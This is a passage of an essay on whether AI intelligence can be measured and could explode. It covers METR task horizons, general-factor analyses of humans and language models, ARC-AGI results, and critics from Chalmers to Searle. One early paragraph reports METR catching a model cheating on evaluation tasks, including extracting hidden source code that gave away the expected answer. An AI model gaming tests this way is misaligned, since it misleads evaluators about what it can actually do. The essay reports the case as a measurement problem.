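| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 9.5 |

The horizon grew 180-fold in just under three years, doubling about every 4.7 months. METR's original paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, possibly shorter since 2024.

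The figures in the middle of the range are fairly stable. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. The figures at the top are much less certain. The margin for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because it solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

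The evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ran into a different problem. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
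|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest of the three values is at least 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

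### Is twice the task length twice the intelligence?

METR's unit allows multiplication, since twelve hours is twice six hours. But the hours measure the length of tasks, and one would need a further argument to show that a model's intelligence grows in proportion to task length.

METR's answer to a common question suggests that task lengths don't add up the way the lengths of rods laid end to end do. Solving 1,000 one-hour math problems in a row does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because the work splits into independent pieces. A long task in METR's sense is more like repairing a complex system in which every fix reveals a new problem. Something other than the hours must therefore make a task hard for a model, such as how much each step depends on the ones before.

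Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means that different doublings on METR's chart can represent very different amounts of progress.

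Walsh's point about logarithms applies here too. The horizons in Lee's table rise steeply when measured in hours, but by two or three at a time when counted in doublings. Forecasters who want to know when a machine could do a month's work have good reason to use hours. But GPT-5's horizon being 45 times as long as GPT-4's does not show that GPT-5 is 45 times as intelligent.

Critics also question what the horizon covers. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that it concerns software tasks and that success half the time is a low standard. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample of people working on unrealistic tasks. METR concedes that its times are probably too long for a professional who already knows the project. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds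 of work, including self-driving and computer use. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed widely. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's records of its employees' work to argue that horizons on real research tasks are far shorter, and that from June to October 2026 they grew much more slowly than METR's trend.

METR revised its measurements in November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update whose title describes AI capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgment. They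 were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the models' new tests for AI systems useful. Human working time is a poor unit for tasks like these, because spending a month on a research idea doesn't ensure that the idea is good.

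## Is intelligence one ability or many?

Measuring intelligence on a scale makes sense only if intelligence is a single thing. Some critics of the singularity deny that it is. In their view, people and machines have many separate abilities, and "intelligence" is only a convenient name for the collection. If so, a machine could become much better at some tasks and stay bad at others, but it would be meaningless to call it a billion times more intelligent, or even 10% more.

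### The case for many abilities

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers speak in New York in 2009 and complained on his blog, Rationally Speaking, that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. When audience members said that intelligence is hard to measure, Chalmers answered that his argument needed only a quantity "G" and some cognitive capacities connected with it. Pigliucci thought this was no clearer. Chalmers's 2010 paper defines all three terms by comparing the intelligence of machines with that of humans and mice, so it leaves "intelligence" itself undefined.

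Two contributors to the 2012 symposium on that paper, the psychiatrist Chris Nunn and the philosopher Jesse Prinz, also doubted the idea of general intelligence. According to Awret, Nunn held that intelligence is hard to define because information depends on its context. The same red flag warns swimmers on a beach and stops the cars in a motor race, so a system that handles information well in one setting may handle it badly in another. Prinz also makes a different objection in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, arguing that if Chalmers's reasoning were right, the singularity would already have happened.

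Chalmers answers Nunn's emphasis on culture by saying that engineers could surround a machine with a culture too. Another contributor, Daniel Dennett, had objected that human concerns would distort any measure of intelligence that people devised. Chalmers responds that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. This response doesn't answer the plurality objection, because people care about many abilities, and those abilities may not increase together.

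Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, argues more broadly in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists at each particular task. He challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, which nobody has a scientific way to do. Squirrels, he says, remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, far beyond what people can do, but are much worse than people at other things. Kelly expects machines to be similarly uneven in their abilities.

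However, trade-offs only limit designs with the same resources. A small workshop must choose between making better chairs and making better tables, but a larger and better equipped one can beat it at both. General language models also now outperform many programs built for one language task, such as summarizing text.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the objection more precise. They accept that general intelligence exists in roughly Legg and Hutter's informal sense, the ability to achieve goals in many environments. But to express this ability as one number, someone has to divide mental work into types of task, weight each type and combine the results. If one formula gives a machine a score of 3.56, another, about equally plausible formula will give it a very different score. They point out that a chart of exponentially growing intelligence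 assumes that systems can be ranked in a single order.

### LeCun and Hassabis

Two AI researchers argued about this publicly in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who had led AI research at Meta, said that general intelligence does not exist. He considers human intelligence highly specialized, and thinks people overlook this because they cannot imagine the problems they cannot solve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize to some extent, but argued that a brain can in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data.

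LeCun answered by calculating that brains can perform only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible visual tasks. Suppose the optic nerve has a million fibers, each either on or off. A visual task with a yes-or-no answer assigns an answer to each of the 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, so listing all the answers takes 2^1,000,000 bits, a number with about 301,000 digits. Describing a brain with 10¹⁴ connections, at 32 bits each, takes only 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, a number with 16 digits.

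The arithmetic is correct, but almost all of these tasks are lists of answers with no pattern. No physical machine could perform most of them either, and nobody would want one to. LeCun's argument rules out universal intelligence, which Hassabis wasn't defending. But it does show that "general" is incomplete without a stated range of tasks. LeCun thought the disagreement was largely about vocabulary.

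### The general factor in people

Psychologists have better evidence for one ability than for many. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern in nearly every collection of mental tests, even among tests as different as defining words and rotating shapes.

A *correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores go together, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one. Spearman explained the positive correlations by a general factor, *g*, that contributes to every score. In his model, each test has a *loading*, its correlation with *g*, and the rest of the score is specific to the test. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 should have a correlation of

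0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

The square of a test's loading is the proportion of the differences in people's scores, or *variance*, that *g* accounts for. Here it is 64% for one test and 36% for the other. Across a typical set of tests, *g* accounts for about 40 to 50% of the variance.

However, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations can arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 independent abilities, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 abilities, so their scores will have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5. With ten such tests, a standard analysis produces one main factor that accounts for about 55% of the variance, although nothing in the mind corresponds to it. Chalmers cites the statistician Cosma Shalizi for the view that *g* is an artifact of this kind. A third explanation is that separate abilities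 help one another develop, as when a child who reads well learns more history.

The correlations also describe differences among people, whose brains all have much the same design, so they need not hold for machines. People who are good at arithmetic tend to have larger vocabularies, but a pocket calculator can do arithmetic without having any vocabulary.

### The general factor in language models

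Researchers have repeated Spearman's analysis with language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of school subjects. Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models and 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average correlation between the tests was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

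Two newer analyses found an even stronger factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives a figure of 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different statistical methods and because a few similar tests will produce a stronger factor than many varied ones.

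The number of factors also depends on the study. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modeling) fitted the scores better than one. Scores on different tasks were still mostly positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.56.

A general factor in language models can easily be explained without assuming a single underlying ability. The models in these samples differ widely in size and training, and spending more on a model usually improves it at most tasks. Shoe size and vocabulary would also correlate in a group of children aged three to fifteen, because both increase with age. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age. The equivalent here would be to compare models with about the same training compute, which would probably weaken the factor.

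Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, or adjustable numbers, had higher general scores, although the benefit shrank as models grew. In their subtitle, they ask whether the factor is evidence of intelligence or of *achievement*, meaning what a system has already learned. A model trained on more textbooks than another will do better on many exams even if it learns no faster. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the strong factor partly as a defect in the benchmarks, since many of them measure the same thing.

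*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between language models' scores on HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge. The two abilities may be nearly independent in language models, but the study accepted correlations from as few as five models. With a sample that small, an observed correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.87 to 0.89.

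### Uneven abilities

Even when test scores show a strong general factor, a system can be much better at some tasks than at others. Suppose three models score 60, 80 and 95 on a mathematics test and 5, 10 and 15 on a planning test, while people average 70 on both. The models' scores on the two tests correlate above 0.99, but the best model is far better than the average person at mathematics and far worse at planning.

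Real AI systems are strong in some abilities and weak in others. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) scored models on ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories. Its total would have been lower if memory had counted for more, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that such weightings are arbitrary.

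Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this pattern "strange intelligence," in which a machine combines superhuman and subhuman abilities. Even within one subject, it can show great insight and then make a mistake that few people would make. They conclude that a foolish error does not prove that a machine lacks great general intelligence. They also conclude that a high score on an IQ test does not show that a machine has broad abilities, since any link between IQ scores and wider abilities was found only in humans. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who rejects the idea that AI must become humanlike before it can become superintelligent.

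### Skill and learning

The computer scientist François Chollet tried to find a more basic ability behind this variety. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a system is more intelligent if it needs less knowledge and experience to master new tasks of a given difficulty, where difficulty depends on what the system already knows. If two people reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000, the first learned far more efficiently.

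Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill in every closed shape. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each has its own rule, so memorizing old answers should not help. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) has harder puzzles of the same type. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of small games without instructions. The player must discover the goal and the rules by acting, and loses points for using more actions than people need.

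| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | about 3% (o3, 2025) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Progress on the first test was slow for years, then jumped in December 2024. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. The extra computation per puzzle raised the score without making the model more efficient.

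People solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, each from a different *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the game. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in memory. OpenAI says that Astra saturates the test, leaving hardly any room for improvement. The foundation considers 62.7% the right figure for comparing models and says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

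Those who believe in a general ability can point out that systems mastered each new test faster than the last. The scores also give some support to the view that intelligence is many abilities. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 98% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, scored only 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. The scoring is strict, but a single ability to learn new things should have carried over better. The gap between Astra's two scores also suggests that managing memory is a separate ability, which software outside the model can supply.

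Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency doesn't settle whether intelligence is one ability or many. A person may learn languages quickly and music slowly, so learning efficiency could itself be many abilities. Chollet doesn't claim that it is a single ability, since he measures it over a chosen range of tasks.

### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

In reply, Chalmers grants most of the objection but argues that an explosion doesn't need a single property called intelligence. It needs only a capacity, *G*, that helps create systems with more of *G*, and another capacity, *H*, that people care about and that increases with *G*. His example of *G* is programming ability, and *H* could be some kind of reasoning.

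Let *G*(*x*) be the level of *G* in a system *x*, and let *G*′(*x*) be the highest level of *G* in any system that *x* can create. The argument has three premises:

- People can create a system with more *G* than they have, so *G*′(people) > *G*(people).
- More *G* brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create *G*. Whenever *G*(*a*) > *G*(*b*), *G*′(*a*)/*G*′(*b*) is at least *G*(*a*)/*G*(*b*).
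- For any level of *H*, there is some level of *G* above which every system exceeds it.

Suppose that people build AI₁, which is 1.1 times as good at programming as they are. By the second premise, the best system AI₁ can create is at least 1.1 times as good as the best that people can create. AI₁ is no better than people's best possible creation, so it can create an AI₂ at least 1.1 times as good as itself. The same step leads to AI₃ and so on, and after *n* generations programming ability is at least 1.1ⁿ times the human level. It passes 100 times that level within 49 generations. If the desired level of *H* requires a thousandfold increase in *G*, 73 generations are enough.

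The third premise is much weaker than the second. Even if *H* rose by only one unit each time *G* became ten times greater, it would still eventually reach any level. Chalmers relaxes the premises further. They only have to hold within one type of system, so the pocket calculator is not a counterexample. *G* also does not have to increase *H* in the same machine, as long as it increases the ability to create machines with *H*. For instance, a brilliant designer might be unhappy but good at designing happy systems.

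This largely answers Pigliucci's complaint that *G* is unspecified. Chalmers doesn't specify it because his argument works for any capacity that meets the conditions, just as one can argue about any even number without naming one. But he still has to show that at least one capacity meets them, and he offers programming only as a reasonable candidate. His second premise is the proportionality thesis applied to one capacity, so he also has to defend that thesis.

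The argument also has more of a measurement problem than it seems to. Its second premise compares ratios of *G*, so it needs a ratio scale for that capacity, even though it doesn't need a scale for intelligence as a whole. Such a ratio scale is too easy to invent. For example, there could be an endless line of machines in which each designs the next, and the best it can manage is a slightly better programmer than itself. If we score the machines 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, each one designs a machine with exactly twice its score, so the second premise is true along the whole line, however small the real improvements are.

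With a scale like that, the significance of an explosion in *G* depends on what *H* measures. If *H* is the share of errors that a machine finds in a program, it might go from 90% to 95% to 97.5% while *G* doubles each time. *G* explodes, but *H* never passes 100%. Chalmers suggests that the degrees of *G* should match our intuitive sense of a system's ability, which would exclude invented scores but brings back the problem of justifying that intuition. Proponents of the explosion would do better to choose an *H* with a natural unit and no low ceiling, such as the number of useful drugs discovered per year, and then show that it depends on programming ability.

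### Better at everything

A simpler reply to Kelly doesn't assume a general ability or a correlation between abilities. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* compares intelligence to playing center field in baseball, which requires running, throwing, hitting and other skills. In its example, major league center fielders are all vastly better at the position than the author because they beat him in every one of those skills. A machine could be more intelligent than people in the same way.

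If a machine scores higher than a person on every ability, its weighted total will also be higher for any choice of positive weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's rival formulas would give different numbers, but they would all rank the machine above the person, as long as each formula rewards improvement in every ability.

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine takes this form, because the machine must surpass people at all intellectual activities. The plurality objection therefore does little to weaken his definition. It is a much bigger problem for Kurzweil's claim of a billionfold increase, since being better at everything does not make a machine any particular number of times more intelligent.

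One exception is enough to defeat the reply. If a machine had an even chance of beating people at each of ten unrelated abilities, its chance of beating them at all ten would be only 1 in 1,024. The chance is much higher if the abilities are correlated, so the reply works best if something like a general factor exists after all. A reader commenting on the post objects that everyone knows which skills a center fielder needs, but nobody has an agreed list for intelligence. If the list included recognizing smells or remembering thousands of acorns, people would not count as more intelligent than dogs or squirrels.

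A machine that was better than people at everything would be more intelligent than they are, but people don't ordinarily require that much to call something more intelligent. An intelligence explosion doesn't require it either, since a machine that was worse than people at judging music could still be better at designing machines. Princeton CITP expects machines to overtake people gradually, in one ability after another. If so, there may be no particular year in which machines reach the human level, and whether a prediction like Kurzweil's 2029 is right depends on which abilities people count.

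### Above the human range

Chalmers's argument requires *H* to keep rising with *G* far beyond the best human performance. Among people, if two abilities have a correlation of 0.7, those who are three standard deviations above average in one are, on average, 2.1 above average in the other. Nobody has observed this pattern at ten standard deviations, but if it held there, a machine that far above the human average in programming would be seven above it in the other ability, further than anyone among eight billion people is likely to be.

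There is some evidence that the correlation between abilities weakens at higher levels of ability. Spearman thought that test scores were less correlated among more able people. In 1989 the psychologists Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel found that correlations between tests were about twice as high in low-scoring groups as in high-scoring ones, although later studies have had mixed results. Machines have also gone far beyond the human range in two abilities that tend to go with others in people. Electronic computers did this in arithmetic in the 1940s and chess programs in chess around 2000, and neither gained any other ability as a result.

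Those machines were specialists, and Chalmers can restrict his argument to systems like language models, in which many abilities have risen together. The restriction helps only if the cause of this shared improvement persists. So far, the main cause has been that developers trained larger models on more text of every kind. Developers increasingly add training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. A machine that designed its successors mainly to be better programmers might also add more of this training, and their other abilities could then fall behind. METR's finding that models lagged on work requiring judgment fits this possibility.

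## Does intelligence belong to a computing system on its own?

People who dispute how to measure a machine's abilities assume that the machine has those abilities by itself. Several critics deny this. Some think intelligence belongs to a whole body, or to a civilization, of which the brain or processor is only a part. Others argue that no program can capture human skill. The philosopher John Searle was willing to assume that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, but denied that they would understand any of it. Some of these objections weaken Good's argument much more than others, since it requires machines that can design better machines, whatever else they lack.

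### Bodies and surroundings

In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a commentary on Chalmers's paper, the AI researcher Francis Heylighen argued that intelligence develops through rich, continuous interaction with the world through the senses and muscles, so a closed system, like a brain in a vat, could not develop it. He thought superhuman intelligence could emerge only in a self-organizing network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the "Global Brain".

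Chalmers discussed confining AI systems to a simulated world as a safety measure. According to Awret, Heylighen thought that this would greatly reduce their abilities and that nobody could successfully simulate senses that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years.

Chalmers answers that if intelligence needs a body and surroundings, engineers can supply both by putting the machine in a robot or simulating an environment along with the brain. He admits that this would take more resources, and his rough timetable adds a century for it to the about two centuries allowed for the brain. Heylighen also suggested that machines would lack values, which would slow an explosion until it leveled off. Chalmers replies that Heylighen's only reason is that values require rich surroundings, and that a machine could have those too.

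On Chalmers's answer, an explosion is still possible but slower. A robot that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for a seed to sprout. Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, similarly argues in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and replies, that expertise requires training, which takes time. The reply there is that many copies of a machine could gain experience simultaneously and share it. This would work for driving, since a thousand cars can collect a thousand hours of experience in an hour, but it wouldn't shorten the wait to find out whether a drug causes harm after five years.

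A robot body might not satisfy every defender of embodiment. *Glamour muscles* (2023) argues that an embodied system constantly renegotiates the function, design and integrity of its own body and actively resists destruction, so having a body and moving it through space is not enough. By this standard, a program that repaired and redesigned the computers it ran on might be more embodied than a walking robot. Good's argument requires machines that do something similar.

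Language models are a problem for the claim that intelligence requires a body, because they learned to explain recipes and correct computer programs without one. Heylighen's supporters could plausibly reply that the models learned from bodily experience secondhand, since people with bodies wrote their training text. But if secondhand experience is enough, a machine doesn't need a body of its own.

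### Civilization as the problem-solver

In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet argued that a mind is one part of a system that includes its body, its environment, other people and their culture. He concluded that improving the mind alone would achieve little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not make a whole factory more productive. Yudkowsky quoted much of the essay and answered it point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

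Chollet based his argument from specialization on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. For example, three tosses of a coin have eight possible outcomes, and any rule for guessing the third toss from the first two is right for exactly four of them. Chollet concluded, as LeCun later did, that general intelligence does not exist. He thought human intelligence was specialized in being human, just as an octopus's is specialized in being an octopus.

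Like LeCun's calculation, the theorem mostly counts cases without any pattern. Yudkowsky replies that the real world is full of patterns, and that a method can be general by working well wherever there are patterns to learn. One such method is Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 5/6 that the next toss is heads. Always giving heads a 73% chance works well only for a coin with about that bias, but Laplace's rule adapts to any fixed bias. A person is more general still. If a coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a probability of about one third for heads, but a person notices the pattern and predicts every toss. Yudkowsky adds that people can walk on the Moon, where no human ancestor ever lived,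 so being "specialized in being human" covers a great deal.

Chollet also argued that if the brain were the main source of problem-solving ability, people with very high IQs should have exceptional power over their circumstances, and mostly they don't. Yudkowsky replies that human brains differ too little for this to be a good test. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster. He also could not have had a complicated new mental mechanism of his own. If a mechanism needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have the full set, so evolution could hardly favor it. Yudkowsky adds that humans reached the Moon even though the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

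Yudkowsky is right that the differences among people do not limit what a machine could do. But his comparison with chimpanzees also supports Chollet's argument, because people 50,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today and did not build rockets either. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. Human intelligence has changed little since the Stone Age, so most of the progress since then must have come from techne.

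Chollet's main argument is that a single AI will be no more able than a single person to build something greater than itself. Building a superhuman AI, he wrote, will take a civilization of billions of people, with their books, computers and science. Yudkowsky answers that one system can sometimes outdo a whole civilization. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about it. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who coordinated their moves online with advice from four strong players.

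However, a computer can simulate Go and chess perfectly, but an AI that designs better AI systems must also test its ideas, which takes chips, electricity and time. Yudkowsky himself guesses that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster might speed up progress only 50-fold, because they would still have to wait for their experiments. If thinking and waiting never overlap, his guess implies that waiting takes up about 2% of research time today. If it takes up 20%, the same increase in thinking speed would make progress only about five times as fast.

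Experience with AI systems in 2025 and 2026 supports Chollet's premise better than his conclusion. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 varied greatly with the software around the model, which means much of its ability depended on its surroundings. Groups of models can also do better than one. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead model with several assistants scored 90% higher than a single model on the company's own research test. The group processed about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic warned that most programming work is harder to divide. But these surroundings are software, so a machine could redesign them in days and copy them in seconds, whereas people took centuries to build libraries and universities.

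AI systems also still depend on human institutions. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, consider language models very effective at writing software if people review the results carefully. They blame AI-written code for frequent outages, including Amazon's in March 2026. Chollet is therefore right that better minds alone are not enough, which is a reason to expect a slower explosion. To rule out an explosion, he would have to show that machines can never take over the other parts of the system.

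Chollet later proposed a different limit in a post that Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and mostly rejects. He described intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound and compared increasing it to making a ball rounder, where improvements hardly matter beyond some point. But nobody has measured how close people are to that bound. A machine that learned no more efficiently than a person could also achieve much more if it had more memory and experience.

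### Rules and first steps

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, criticized artificial intelligence from the 1960s until his death in 2017. Early AI researchers tried to write down the facts and rules that people supposedly use when they think. Dreyfus argued that skilled people mostly don't use rules. A learner may change gear at a speed set by the instructor, but an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the state of the road. The experienced driver usually can't state a rule that would produce the same driving.

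*A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) also criticized the forecasts. In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had noticed that optimists treated each early success as a first step toward a thinking machine, which assumes that the remaining steps exist. Dreyfus compared this to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky. *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* used a similar comparison, in which a monkey climbs a tree and gets a little nearer to the moon. Dreyfus saw no reason to believe that AI was possible at all, and attributed the excitement about the singularity to a desperate wish to escape death.

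Neural networks supported what Dreyfus said about rules but weakened the case for his pessimism. A language model learns to be tactful from examples rather than written rules, and its developers can't state the rules either. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart discussed this approach, contrasting a school of AI based on logic and symbols with one based on statistics, whose members saw their work as idealized neuroscience. The brothers doubted that a network would generalize as people do unless it was very much like a human brain. Language models generalize well enough to discuss almost any subject, although their design only loosely resembles a brain. Dreyfus died before these models appeared, so he couldn't respond to them.

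The first step fallacy is still a good warning against extrapolating from test scores to superintelligence. Early success does not guarantee later success, but that does not show there is an obstacle. We know that trees don't reach the moon because we know how tall trees grow and how far away the moon is, but nobody has comparable knowledge about neural networks and superintelligence.

### Can anyone model a mind?

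The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argued in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) that no mathematical model of human dialogue is possible, so no program can implement one. They concluded that a machine cannot have general intelligence, because it would have to be able to emulate human dialogue.

Within a few years, language models were holding long and fluent conversations. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) responds that machines can create only partial emulations of the mind, much as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. This claim is weaker than it may seem, because partial forecasts are still useful, and a partial emulation of a chip designer might still design better chips than any human.

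Their 2026 paper gives the mathematical basis of the argument. They describe people and their environments as *complex systems*, which keep evolving, depend on context and never settle into a fixed set of possible states. Such systems are *non-ergodic*, meaning roughly that one long history need not resemble the average over all possible histories. They borrow a simple example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average multiplier is

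(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05,

which looks like a gain of 5% per round. But one win and one loss multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, a stake of $100 has grown to about $13,000 on average, because a few gamblers get extremely rich, while the typical gambler has 52 cents left.

Machine learning relies on the data in use being of the same kind as the data in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never satisfies this assumption, so excellent results in training guarantee nothing about later performance. They are right, but people have no such guarantee either, and lacking one does not mean that a system will fail. Some non-ergodic processes can also be modeled. A few lines of arithmetic fully describe Peters's gamble, for example. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems are not that simple.

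In his answer to Chollet, Yudkowsky mentions that a standard question for anyone who claims to have proved AI impossible is why the proof doesn't rule out humans too. Landgrebe and Smith say that intelligence is the ability to respond appropriately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and that the human brain has it. As materialists, they accept that a physical system has this ability. Some of their opponents infer that a computer could do the same by simulating the brain's physics. Landgrebe and Smith respond that nobody could ever get the necessary data, because an exact simulation would have to start from the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles.

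This is a good reply to the proposal for an exact simulation, but developers don't need one. Evolution produced brains without any model of a brain, and training produces networks whose workings nobody specified. Landgrebe and Smith address training by discussing a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as you like. They point out that the theorem assumes a fixed function and does not show that training will find the right network. Both points are true, but the main evidence for neural networks is their performance, not this theorem.

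Landgrebe and Smith therefore also question the test scores. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. In February 2026, OpenAI reported flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that a strong model had often failed. It also found that some models could reproduce published solutions from memory. Memorization inflates scores, but many of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses private code to make memorization harder, leading models scored about 23% at its release in 2025, compared with over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer problems are also longer and harder, and that faulty tests do not prove their thesis, because a bad test cannot show that an ability is missing.

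Landgrebe and Smith make a checkable prediction that tests with new and regularly replaced material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences missing from their training data. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against this. They could answer that each game is a small, closed world with fixed rules, unlike a workplace or a marriage. But conversation is not a closed world, and in 2019 they used it as their example of something no program could emulate.

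If they were right, nobody could build the first machine in Good's series, so there would be no intelligence explosion. The same would follow if Dreyfus were right to doubt that AI is possible. So far, though, the evidence from language models counts against both views.

### The Chinese room

Searle's objection would hold even if a machine passed every test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that he introduced it in 1980 to show that digital computers cannot understand language or think. In his thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the instructions to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. The person runs the program without understanding a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program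 can never be enough for understanding.

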